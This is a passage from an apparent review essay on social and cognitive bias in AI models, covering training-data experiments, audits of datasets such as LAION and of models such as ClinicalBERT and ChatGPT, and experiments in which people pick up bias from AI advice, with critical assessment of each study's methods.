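Trhlik and colleagues trained small fill-in-the-blank models, which took about 30 hours of processor time, compared with 500 for a standard model of that type. For every sentence with a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender swapped, which made the corpus 59% larger. The model trained on this corpus had clearly less bias, by the average of CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, than one trained on the original. Adding the same number of randomly chosen duplicate sentences reduced the model's language skill just as much but lowered its bias only slightly. So most of the reduction in bias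 came from the gender balance of the text, at least in models of this size.

### Removing Reddit and filtering for quality

Less targeted changes to the training data have less predictable effects. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that other researchers had trained in the same way on different mixtures of text. Each score below has a margin of about 2 points either way.

| Training text | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
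| --- | --- | --- |
| Dolma 1.7 | 56.2% | 61.0% |
| Dolma 1.7 without Reddit | 56.3% | 60.4% |
| Falcon+CC | 56.1% | 61.7% |
| Falcon+CC, top 10% by a quality filter | 59.8% | 63.7% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 10% by the same filter | 57.3% | 62.9% |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 10% by an educational-text filter | 55.4% | 60.3% |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 3% by an educational-text filter | 52.0% | 60.0% |

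Removing Reddit from the training data barely changed the overall score on either benchmark. Gender scores moved closer to 50% on both, but race scores moved in opposite directions, which reflects differences between the benchmarks as much as the effect of removing Reddit. The general quality filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points on one corpus and lowered it by almost 2 on another.

Yahia and colleagues conclude that the effect of filtering depends on the corpus and the type of bias. Their figures show a more regular pattern on DCLM-Baseline, where the CrowS-Pairs score fell from 59% to 55% and then to 52% as the educational filter became stricter. The StereoSet score also fell, but by no more than its margin of error.

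Each mixture had only one model, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Yahia and colleagues estimated how much chance matters from ten Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the model's starting numbers and the order of the training text. Overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%. The seed could therefore easily explain a 2-point change, but it is unlikely to explain a 7-point drop. Scores for single types of bias are even less reliable. The score for physical appearance varied by 19 points between seeds, a difference of only 14 of the category's 72 pairs.

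### What post-training changes

OLMo 2 1B still scored 60% on CrowS-Pairs after supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and a final stage of reinforcement learning. Yahia and colleagues also measured how much more probable the stereotyped sentence was than its opposite in three model families. For stereotypes about professions, post-training widened this gap by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5, and narrowed it by 9% in Llama 3.2.

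They then scrambled the models' internal representation of the group word ("Italy" in the example above), which weakens the preference for the stereotype, and restored the internal signals one location at a time to see which brought the preference back. The same locations mattered before and after post-training. Signals copied from the pretrained version into the post-trained one, or the other way round, restored the preference about as well as the model's own.

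Yahia and colleagues infer that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. Their results don't establish this, because they come from ordinary post-training rather than post-training designed to reduce stereotypes.

Earlier work on cognitive biases had suggested the opposite. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) gave language models classic psychology tests, including one for the certainty effect, people's tendency to overvalue a sure thing. The model first chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000, then between an 80% chance of $4,000 and $3,000 for certain. In both cases the $4,000 gamble is worth more on average. The bias score is how much the share of $3,000 choices rises when that option becomes certain.

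The pretrained GPT-3 scored 0.00. A version with instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, scored 0.24, and a later version also trained with RLHF scored 0.67. Instruction tuning raised Mistral's score from 0.03 to 0.29. The tuned models also showed more bias than the pretrained ones on most of the other tests.

However, a pretrained model can score near zero without weighing the options well. In a related shopping test, the pretrained GPT-3 nearly always chose the last option. When the researchers first showed the pretrained Mistral a few unrelated questions to convey the format, its certainty score rose to 0.31, about the level of the tuned version. Mistral's bias seems to have been present before tuning, which mainly made it show in the answers. The other pretrained models' scores stayed close to zero even with examples, so this explanation may not hold for them.

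Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested more directly whether a model's biases come from its pretraining or its instruction data. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and tuned each one separately on each model's instruction dataset, three times with different seeds. They then measured 32 cognitive biases in the resulting models. Models that shared a pretrained model had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data. On a scale where 1 means tight, separate clusters and values near 0 mean overlapping ones, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned.

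A score of 0.10 is still low, so much of the variation followed neither factor. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining text, so the result doesn't show that the data caused the difference.

The 2023 and 2025 results are more compatible than their titles suggest. Tuning can greatly change the strength of a bias, and the pretrained model strongly affects its direction. For example, on a belief-bias test using valid arguments with believable conclusions, T5's score rose from about zero to 0.50 after its original tuning, while OLMo's fell to −0.32. Most of the models kept the same direction of bias on this test after the researchers swapped the instruction data.

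### Why this doesn't refute the theory

Stereotype scores hardly moved after preference tuning in OLMo 2, even though preference tuning can turn a 55% majority of raters into near-unanimity. The score can't detect this kind of sharpening because it only counts how often the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability than its counterpart. If the stereotyped sentence has 60% of the probability that the two sentences share, and tuning raises this to 98%, the score stays the same.

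The measure of how much more probable the stereotyped sentence is would detect such a change, but it moved only modestly. This is probably because the raters compared answers to users' requests, and few of them can ever have had to choose between a sentence calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. The formula predicts what happens to answers that raters prefer or reject, not to sentences unrelated to their choices.

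The 2025 experiment did not test the formula either, since it swapped example answers and left out preference tuning. The closest comparison is the rise from 0.24 to 0.67 between the two GPT-3 versions in *Instructed to Bias*, which is the direction the theory would predict if raters favoured the sure thing. But OpenAI did not publish the details of either version's training, and the versions may differ in other ways. A proper test would measure how raters split between, say, warm and matter-of-fact letters about women, and how often the model wrote each kind before and after tuning on those ratings.

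### Training a model on its own biographies

The feedback loop is easier to set up with a small model. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has only half a billion adjustable numbers, on 27,752 human-written biographies, in equal numbers from 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies and trained it on those, for five rounds. In the "seeded" runs, the model completed the openings of human biographies, writing about half of the text on average. In the "few-shot" runs, it saw three human examples and wrote a whole biography itself.

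To measure bias, the researchers had the model read biographies written by people and choose between the right profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, they subtracted the share of women's biographies the model got right from the share of men's. To get the equal-opportunity gap, they squared these differences, averaged them across professions and took the square root. The gap is zero if the model is equally accurate for men and women in every profession. They tracked general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. As a control, they kept training another copy of the model on the human-written biographies alone.

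| Further rounds | Seeded: gap | Seeded: MMLU | Few-shot: gap | Few-shot: MMLU | Human text only: gap | Human text only: MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% | 12.6 | 40.3% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% | 11.3 | 38.2% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% | 12.4 | 36.3% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% | 12.6 | 34.6% |
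| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% | – | – |

After four further rounds, the seeded model and the human-text control had lost about the same amount of general ability, so most of that loss probably comes from repeated training on a small set of biographies. But the gap had grown to 20.4 in the seeded model and stayed near 12.6 in the control, which suggests that the model's own text caused the extra bias. Among nurses, the model had originally recognised women 9 points more often than men, and by the fifth seeded round the difference was 43 points.

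In the few-shot runs, the gap peaked in the second round and then fell back almost to where it began. The fall probably doesn't mean the model became fairer, because a gap can also shrink when a model gets worse for everyone. By the fifth round, the model's MMLU score was at the level of random guessing, and it chose the right profession 72% of the time, down from 80%.

Proskurina and colleagues claim that bias gets worse before general ability does, and so could serve as an early warning. Their MMLU scores only partly support this. In the first seeded round, the gap grew by 2.7 points while MMLU barely moved. But over the next two rounds, MMLU fell by more than 6 points while the gap stayed flat, and the big jump in bias came only in the fourth round. The first-round increase was also no larger than the one from the original training on human biographies, which took the gap from 10.3 to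 13.2. The researchers point out that the model got steadily better at predicting its training text, but they measured this on each round's own synthetic text, which may have become easier to predict.

A second set of runs fits the claim better. The researchers started each round from a fresh copy of the model and used the previous round's model only to write the biographies. In the seeded version, the gap rose to 17.5 in the first round with no loss on MMLU. After five rounds the gap was 17.9, and MMLU had fallen by 3 points. So the bias did rise before MMLU fell, but it rose in the first round and then stopped growing, rather than compounding with each generation.

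The results are noisier than the combined gap suggests. Over the seeded rounds, the gap for physicians went from 15 points to 29, 15, 5, 44 and then 12. The same seeded model's stereotype score on the gender items of CrowS-Pairs fell slightly, from 58% to 56%, while its bias on another benchmark doubled. Proskurina and colleagues also caution that larger models may respond differently. Each round trained the model only on biographies it had written or completed. A developer who collects text from the web gets a mix of human and model-written text, and a model trained on that mix should drift less, according to Taori and Hashimoto's bound.

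## Audits of datasets and released models

Most of the training experiments used small models, which are practical to train many times. Auditors instead study the datasets and models that people use, without changing them.

### Whose writing is in the data

Much of the text in training corpora comes from Common Crawl, a web archive run by a non-profit. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts its size at more than 300 billion pages and notes that it excludes pages behind a login, and therefore a lot of social media. GPT-3, BLOOM and Falcon were trained on filtered versions of it, according to *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026). The filtered versions have their own skews. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that C4, a well-known English one, leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents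 and US news.

Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026), in *FineWeb-CLaR*, tried to identify where in the world 30.9 billion pages in two open collections came from. They inferred each page's region from its web address, using endings such as .uk, and could place only 26% of the pages. British English was the largest group, with 1.33 billion pages. They found 546 pages in Chichewa from Malawi, where millions speak the language. Both counts are rough. American sites mostly use .com, which isn't tied to a country, and this is probably why British English came out ahead of American English. The method will also have missed any Chichewa pages on .com sites.

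An audit of a sample can find gaps that the full dataset doesn't have. An earlier version of this audit used about a fiftieth of the English pages, and the Caribbean seemed to be missing on all 14 cultural topics the researchers tracked. The gap disappeared when they included every page, although a region needed only 50 pages on a topic to count as covered.

A language's page count can also exaggerate how many people its data represents. In a third of the language-and-region groups that Al Ghussin and colleagues examined closely, a single website supplied more than half of the pages. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) found that a content farm, which mass-produces pages to attract clicks, made up 5.3% of the Slovak part of one of the two collections.

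The people who judge chatbots' answers are no more representative. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by having users compare them. English speakers make up 26% of internet users, but 76% of the conversations were in English. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian each appeared once. Tuning magnifies the majority's preferences, so if a developer tuned a model on these users' preferences, it would magnify those of English speakers.

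### Hateful captions, and what filters remove

LAION is a family of public datasets that pair images from the web with their captions. Developers trained image generators such as Stable Diffusion on LAION data. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) reported pornography, racist slurs and images of rape in the smaller dataset, LAION-400M.

For *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues ran an automatic hate-speech detector on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, a dataset about five times as large. The detector classed 0.298% of the LAION-400M sample and 0.344% of the LAION-2B-en sample as hateful, targeted or aggressive. At the second rate, about one caption in 300, the full LAION-2B-en dataset would contain some 8 million such captions.

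The researchers conclude that scaling up a dataset makes hateful content worse. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of size because, as they acknowledge, LAION's makers had also loosened the rule for how well a caption must match its image. The result also depends on how the detector measures hate. It scored a caption complaining that Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants 0.90 out of 1, though some readers would call the caption a political opinion.

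Removing offensive text can introduce another skew. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran English sentences from Common Crawl through four filters of the kind developers use on training data. Among the sentences that at least one filter flagged, a list of sexual words used in making C4 flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of racist and misogynist slurs showed a slight difference in the opposite direction, flagging 3.5% and 5.7%.

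The comparison included only sentences that had already triggered a filter, so these rates don't measure what share of all writing about transgender people the filters would remove. Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. That figure may be too high for flagged text in general, because the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed.

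### From captions to pictures

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to detect about 277 million people in the dataset's images and labelled the 200 million who appeared large enough to classify. Their classifier labelled 42% as men and 35% as women, and could not classify the rest. It labelled 28% as "White", about four times as many as in the next largest group, and could not classify race or ethnicity for more than half. The labels are based on appearance. When two people checked a sample, they agreed with each other about race only slightly more often than with the classifier.

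The researchers then selected images whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime. Relative to their share of the whole dataset, people who looked Middle Eastern appeared in these images about three times as often, people who looked Black one and a half times as often, and people who looked White 22% less often. A caption about a crime may refer to a victim or a police officer, so these figures don't measure how often captions call members of each group criminals.

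With every image labelled, Girrbach and colleagues could test whether the models' gender biases match the data. For more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they computed women's share of the images with that word in the caption. They also used two versions of Stable Diffusion to generate about 100 images of each kind of person. Those models had been trained on a larger LAION dataset, which the researchers expected to be similar. In a linear fit, women's share in the data accounted for about 64% of the variation in their share in the generated images. For CLIP, a type of model that matches images with text, the figure was between 57% and 71%, depending on the test images.

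At this scale too, models are mostly skewed in the same direction as their training data. We can't tell from the linear fit whether they inherited the skews or amplified them, because the results of a model that exactly doubled every departure from equal shares would also fall on a straight line.

### What released models produce

Audits of outputs need a reference as well, and for most stereotypes people disagree about what it should be. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, chose one they could check, that women are younger than men. US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men at work. Yet women looked younger than men in nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, YouTube and other sites. On IMDb, a film database that gives celebrities' real ages, the average gap was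 6.5 years. Google's pictures of production and service workers showed the men as older, although the women were older in every census year examined.

In June 2024 the researchers had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write 34,560 CVs for 54 occupations. They varied the applicant's name, using men's and women's names matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. On average, the women in the CVs were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience. ChatGPT then scored the CVs from 1 to 100. It gave older applicants higher scores, and age raised men's scores more than women's, but among young applicants women scored higher than men.

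A gap of 1.6 years is visible only across thousands of CVs. Someone who asked for a single sample CV would see a plausible applicant. No employer read these CVs, so we can't tell from the audit whether they would have changed anyone's decision.

Guilbeault and colleagues describe ChatGPT as amplifying the bias. They compare it with the workforce, where the gap is about zero, rather than with its training data, which outsiders can't see. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a small model on 37 novels by women, mostly from the nineteenth century, so that they would know exactly what was in its training data.

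Some biases appear only when a test hints at a person's group, such as their race, without naming it. In 2024 Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models make covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect. According to *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026), Hofmann and colleagues found that post-training had suppressed open bias without removing its source.

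Stories leave more room for stereotypes than CVs do. For *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, by then an old model, for love stories about a nurse. By default, the nurse was a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening words made the nurse male, more of the couples were same-sex, though some stories that began with "nurse and his partner" still had a female nurse. Lee's *Are Bots More Biased Than Humans?* reports that in another recent test, by Wölfle and Schmuck, ChatGPT's outputs differed more between women and men than comparable human work did. The human work used for comparison may differ from the data ChatGPT learned from.

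Developers run their own tests and report the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded to prompts about "bias and integrity" and two other areas much as its earlier models had. It reported the same of Sonnet 5. In September it said Mythos 5.1 had mixed results compared with Mythos 5 on Anthropic's standard safety tests, which include tests for bias. Readers can learn from such comparisons whether a new model is better or worse than the last one, but not how far either is from treating people equally.

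### One occupation, four references

Whether a set of pictures counts as biased depends on what it is compared with, as with the pronouns that Wang and Russakovsky tested. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) report that 10% of the engineers Stable Diffusion generates are women, while 25% of the training images with "engineer" in the caption show women. If, hypothetically, women held 10% of engineering jobs in the country where someone uses the pictures, the generated pictures would match the workforce but still underrepresent women relative to the training images.

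| Reference | Women among engineers | Verdict on the model's 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All training images of engineers | 25% | Amplified by 15 points |
| Training images whose captions don't mention gender | 10% | Inherited without amplification |
| The workforce (invented figure) | 10% | Accurate |
| Equal shares | 50% | 40 points too low |

The 15 points are the difference between the generated images' distance from an equal split, |10 − 50| = 40 points, and the training images' distance, |25 − 50| = 25 points.

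All four verdicts are correct, but they are answers to different questions. Someone illustrating a report on today's workforce might want the pictures to match it, while a publisher of careers books for children might want equal shares. That choice depends on what the pictures are for and can't be settled by measurement. Whether the model added to the skew in its data is a factual question, but the first two rows of the table seem to give opposite answers.

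Seshadri and colleagues investigated this conflict across 62 occupations. They had Stable Diffusion generate 500 images for each occupation with each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and compared these with up to 500 training images per occupation. At first the model seemed to amplify gender skews by an average of 12.6 points. But the prompts never mentioned gender, while about 60% of the training captions did. Captions mention gender more often when it is unexpected. For example, 68% of the images of female mechanics had a gender word in the caption, compared with 30% of those of male mechanics. The captions without gender words, which the prompts resemble, therefore go with a more stereotyped set of images.

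The researchers repeated the comparison with training captions that were closer to the prompts, and then used the captions themselves as prompts.

| What the researchers compared | Average amplification |
| --- | --- |
| Short prompts with all captions that name the occupation | 12.6 points |
| Short prompts with captions that contain no gender words | 8.7 points |
| Short prompts with the most similar captions | 6.8 points |
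| Short prompts with similar captions that contain no gender words | 4.4 points |
| Captions used as prompts | 0.7 points |
| Captions used as prompts, only those without gender words | 2.1 points |

The figure of 0.7 points makes the model look better than it is. When a caption says "female mechanic", the model only has to follow the instruction, and it drew the stated gender 98% of the time. Seshadri and colleagues also point out that people seldom write prompts that match a training caption word for word. The 4.4 points for short prompts is the more relevant figure. It is an average over prompts whose results ranged from 1.1 points for "A photo of the face of" someone to 8.7 for "A portrait photo of" them. For attorneys, the portrait prompt produced mostly men and "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women, so an auditor who tried only one prompt could have reported a skew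 in either direction.

Most of the apparent amplification thus came from comparing the wrong captions, but some remained. The source of the remainder is hard to identify even though LAION is public, because Stable Diffusion interprets prompts with a component whose training data isn't public. Whatever the cause, users still get pictures in which 10% of the engineers are women. The result also helps explain why matching the overall share of women in the data to the desired share may not be enough. If a developer added thousands of pictures captioned "female engineer", the model might learn to draw women when asked for a "female engineer" but still draw men when asked for an "engineer".

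### A model that seems to contradict its data

Soetan's own audit, by contrast, appears to show a model whose biases mostly do not come from its data. The model, ClinicalBERT, predicts missing words and was trained on hospital notes from a database of more than 40,000 patients. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes and varied how each described the patient, for example as a Black woman or a white man. One sentence has a blank for what the patient became when staff tried to reposition them. Soetan measured how each description changed the probability of words such as "agitated" and "refused", compared with describing the patient as a white man.

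Of 32 statistically significant differences, 21 (65.6%) were in the opposite direction to the word frequencies in the notes. For Black patients, 12 of 15 were. For example, the word "requested" appeared 8.5 times per 10,000 words in notes about Black patients and 4.5 times in notes about white patients, but the model gave it a lower probability when the patient was Black. Soetan concludes that the bias comes mainly from amplification inside the model and that rebalancing the training data is unlikely to fix it on its own.

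This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Soetan counts a difference as amplification when it points in the opposite direction from the data, but Wang and Russakovsky's directional measure would score these reversals as negative. Some of them weaken an unflattering association. The word "refused" appeared in the notes about twice as often for Black patients as for white patients, but the model assigned it a lower probability for Black women than for white men.

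The audit also has the problem that Seshadri and colleagues found in their first comparison. Soetan sorted the notes by the race in each patient's admission record, but the model learned only from the words of the notes, which may not mention race. Its associations with the word "Black" depend on the sentences that contain the word, and these may differ from the rest of the notes about Black patients. Soetan concedes that such sentences may be rare.

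The word counts also seem to be very small. All the published rates for Hispanic patients are multiples of about 4.17 per 10,000 words, as a sample of only 2,400 words would produce. If so, "agitated" appeared once in these patients' notes. Its rate was just below the rate for white patients, so the model's higher probability for Hispanic men counts as a contradiction. One more occurrence would have made it an agreement. The totals also refer to 32 significant differences, but the paper's complete lists contain 17.

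None of this affects the simpler finding that ClinicalBERT's predictions for the same sentence change with the patient's stated race and gender. An auditor can check this without the training data, because the standard for comparison is equal treatment. To find out where the differences come from, researchers would have to change how the notes describe patients and retrain the model.

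## Experiments on people: perception and stereotypes

To test whether a model's bias affects people, researchers show them biased output and compare their judgements with their earlier ones, or with those of people who saw something else. In several of these experiments, people picked up some of the bias, but one with 1,881 participants found no such effect.

### From people to a network and back to people

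*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments, with 1,401 participants, in which a bias passed from one group of people to a neural network and then to a second group. The researchers first showed 50 people 100 sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces in each set were on average more sad or more happy. The faces were computer-made blends of a sad and a happy expression, so the researchers knew the right answer, which was "sad" for half of the sets. Participants answered "sad" 53% of the time, a bias of 3 percentage points toward "sad".

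The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets, half of them sad. The network called 65% of them sad, amplifying the bias from 3 percentage points to 15. Judged only by accuracy, the network would have seemed slightly better than the people, since it was right 66% of the time, compared with their 63%.

Glickman and Sharot suspected that the network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were so inconsistent. To check, they trained it again on labels with the same 3-point bias but different amounts of noise.

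| Labels the network learned from | Labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Bias of the network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct labels | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct labels, with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random labels, 53% of them "sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

The network reproduced the bias without amplifying it when the labels were nearly clean, but classified every set as sad when the labels were random. A network that always picks the most probable label should do this when the faces carry no information about the label and "sad" is always slightly more probable.

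Next, 50 new people worked with the network trained on participants' answers. In each of 300 rounds, they judged a set of faces, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. They switched in 33% of the rounds in which the network gave a different answer. More importantly, their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's, shifted toward "sad". They answered "sad" 49.9% of the time when working alone and 56.3% of the time when working with the network, rising from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last.

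These people had almost no bias for the network to strengthen, because their slight initial lean towards "sad" had disappeared with practice before they interacted with it. They also ended up less biased than the network. So the amplification happened in the network, and the people then picked up most of the amplified bias.

Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but they tested only one round of it. They did not train a second network on the new participants' answers to see whether it was more biased than the first.

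### Does it matter that the adviser is an AI?

The researchers repeated the experiment with people in place of the network. A second group studied the first group's answers to 100 sets of faces and then judged ten new sets alone. They answered "sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly more than the first group's 53%. A third group worked with the second group's answers, and their own bias didn't grow.

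This comparison mixes two differences. The network's answers were more biased than the people's, and participants may also trust an AI more than a stranger. To separate these, Glickman and Sharot ran two more versions with false labels. One group of 50 saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person, and another saw people's answers but believed they came from an AI.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Rise in "sad" answers over baseline | Switched when the source disagreed |
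| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network | AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| Network | Person | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| People | Person | 0.9 points (not significant) | 11% |

The label had the larger effect on whether people switched on the spot, while the source had the clearer effect on the bias they learned. In the last block, participants who had believed the network was a person answered "sad" 55.3% of the time, compared with 54.6% for those who had believed that other people's answers came from an AI. The second group could not be expected to go much higher, because only about 55% of the answers it saw were "sad". A person whose answers were as lopsided as the network's would therefore probably have passed on a good deal of bias too, and the network's contribution was mainly its larger bias.

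### Moving dots, and an accurate AI

Glickman and Sharot ruled out the possibility that people simply remember the AI's answers and repeat them. In their experiment, 120 people watched a cloud of moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. Before seeing an algorithm's answer, participants decided how much weight to give it and how much to give their own. They worked with three algorithms in turn. One always gave the correct percentage, one overestimated it by 25 points on average, and one made errors of about the same size but in both directions.

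Participants' own estimates were 0.6 points too high at the start and 2.7 points too high while they worked with the biased algorithm. With the other two algorithms, they were 1.2 or 1.3 points too high, which is not significantly different from the start. In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks. Their average bias grew by roughly a point per block and reached 5 points, about a fifth of the algorithm's bias.

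The accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5, a larger improvement than with either of the other algorithms. Practice can't explain the difference, because the researchers varied the order in which people worked with the three algorithms. The accurate algorithm in effect showed people the right answer after each attempt. People seem to learn from an algorithm's answers whether or not they are correct.

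Participants misjudged how much each algorithm had influenced them. They reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one had, and that the biased one had influenced them about as much as the noisy one, which had not made them more biased. By two statistical measures, the accurate and biased algorithms had influenced them equally. That comparison is rough, because the researchers had to put a drop in error and a shift to the right on a common scale. But the participants clearly failed to notice a bias they had picked up within about half an hour of work.

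### Pictures of financial managers

Glickman and Sharot ran a test involving social groups, unlike the experiments with grids of faces and moving dots. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to make 100 pictures of financial managers, 85 of which showed White men. Fifty people saw three of these pictures together for 1.5 seconds in each of 100 rounds. Another 50 people saw abstract patterns called fractals instead. Before and after, everyone looked at photographs of six people (a White man and woman, an Asian man and woman, and a Black man and woman) and picked the one most likely to be a financial manager.

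People chose the White man 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38.2% afterwards. In the control group, the rate fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The two groups' changes differed significantly, and a follow-up experiment with a slightly different task gave the same result. The increase closed about a ninth of the gap between the original 32.4% and the 85% of generated pictures that showed White men.

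It is less clear that these people became more biased, because the right answer is uncertain. Glickman and Sharot note that only 44% of financial managers in the United States are men, and only some of those men are White. But the question was who is *most likely* to be a financial manager. Someone who believes that White men are the largest group could reasonably choose the White man every time, so how often participants chose him doesn't measure how common they think White male managers are. Participants also knew that the pictures were supposed to show financial managers, and answered soon after seeing them. Some may have treated the pictures as information about the job, or guessed what the researchers were looking for.

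### Errors that remain when the AI is switched off

In the faces experiment, people's first answers became more biased while the network was still taking part. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested people after the AI was removed. Participants sorted squares filled with dark and light dots, presented as tissue samples from patients. In one version, samples with more dark dots were positive for an invented disease and those with more light dots were negative. The "AI" was a set of prepared labels that were right for most samples but always wrong for those with 40% dark and 60% light dots.

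The task was easy for people working alone, who misclassified about 6% of these key samples and almost none of the others. Students who saw the AI's labels got 22% of the key samples wrong, and people recruited online who saw them in two later experiments got more than 30% wrong. Those two experiments also had a phase without the AI. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) repeated the test with new participants. The table shows the errors on the key samples, excluding a group in the 2026 experiment that received a warning.

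| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023, 199 people | With AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| 2023, 197 people | With AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| | Alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |
| 2026, 243 people | With AI, then alone | 35% | 24% |
| | Alone throughout | 4% | 6% |

In all three experiments, people who had used the AI kept making the same mistake it made after they stopped using it, at least three times as often as people who had never used it. Practising alone first did not help. The group that began without the AI had almost mastered the task, but did as badly as the other participants once they saw the AI's labels.

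Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. People may have stopped looking closely while the AI was on and needed time to start again, or they may have learned a wrong rule from it. To help decide between these, the researchers included samples with equal numbers of dark and light dots, which the AI had never labelled. Looking closely can't show how to classify such samples, yet people who had used the AI tended to classify them in the direction of its bias. In the second of the 2023 experiments, they did so for 3.7 of the five samples on average, compared with 2.7 among people who hadn't yet used it. This favours the second explanation, though both could be partly true.

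Unlike the people watching the moving dots, many participants noticed that the AI made mistakes. In the experiment with 197 people, 81% said they had. In the 2026 experiment, participants who noticed mistakes without a warning estimated the AI's error rate at 19% on average, close to the true 17%. They could tell roughly how often the AI was wrong without working out which samples it got wrong. The standard deviation of participants' own error rates with the AI was as large as the average, which suggests that some people followed the AI nearly every time on the key samples and others hardly ever.

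The 2026 replication has two weaknesses. The same two researchers ran it with the same task, so it doesn't show that the effect would appear elsewhere. Also, the group that never used the AI misclassified 13% of the mirror-image samples, which had the proportions of dark and light dots reversed and which the AI always classified correctly. That group may by chance have tended toward the opposite of the AI's error, which would exaggerate the gap between the groups.

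The 2023 paper also states that biased advice can affect behaviour "in the long term", but participants did the second phase immediately after the first. Outside specialists doubted how far the result applies to doctors. In Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*, Joseph Kvedar, a professor of dermatology at Harvard Medical School, called the design "almost flawless" as psychology but pointed out that it included no medical professionals and no approved diagnostic software. A radiologist with twenty years of experience has a much firmer rule to rely on than someone who learned about dark and light dots ten minutes earlier.

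### Advice that follows a stereotype or reverses it

Gender stereotypes are firmer in another way, because people already hold them before the experiment. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) first measured participants' stereotypes and then tried to push them in both directions. In four experiments, 782 people looked at faces of young White men and women and picked words from a list to describe each person's character. Other people had already rated how strongly each word fits the stereotype of a man or of a woman. A participant's bias was the difference between the average rating of the words they chose for men and the average rating of the words they chose for women. It would be zero if they described men and women in the same way.

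Participants in every group showed some bias when working alone. They then judged new faces with recommendations they believed came from an AI. When the AI recommended stereotypically male words for men and female words for women, their bias grew. When it did the opposite, their bias reversed, and they described women in more "male" terms than men. The pattern was the same in all four experiments. The first two used highlighted words as recommendations, and the other two used short character sketches by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model.

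Allan and colleagues also report that stereotyped advice carried over into people's choices more than reversed advice did. In the second experiment, participants' bias was 46% as large as the bias in the stereotyped advice, and 29% as large in the opposite direction when the advice was reversed. But participants already had some stereotyped bias before the advice, and this measure doesn't subtract it. Suppose someone starts with a stereotyped bias of 0.2 points, and advice with a bias of 2 points in either direction moves them 0.7 points in that direction. They end at 0.9 with stereotyped advice, which is 45% of the advice's bias, and at −0.5 with reversed advice, which is 25%. Equal persuasion would therefore produce similar figures to those reported. With the GPT-3.5 sketches, the difference between the two kinds of advice was smaller and not statistically significant.

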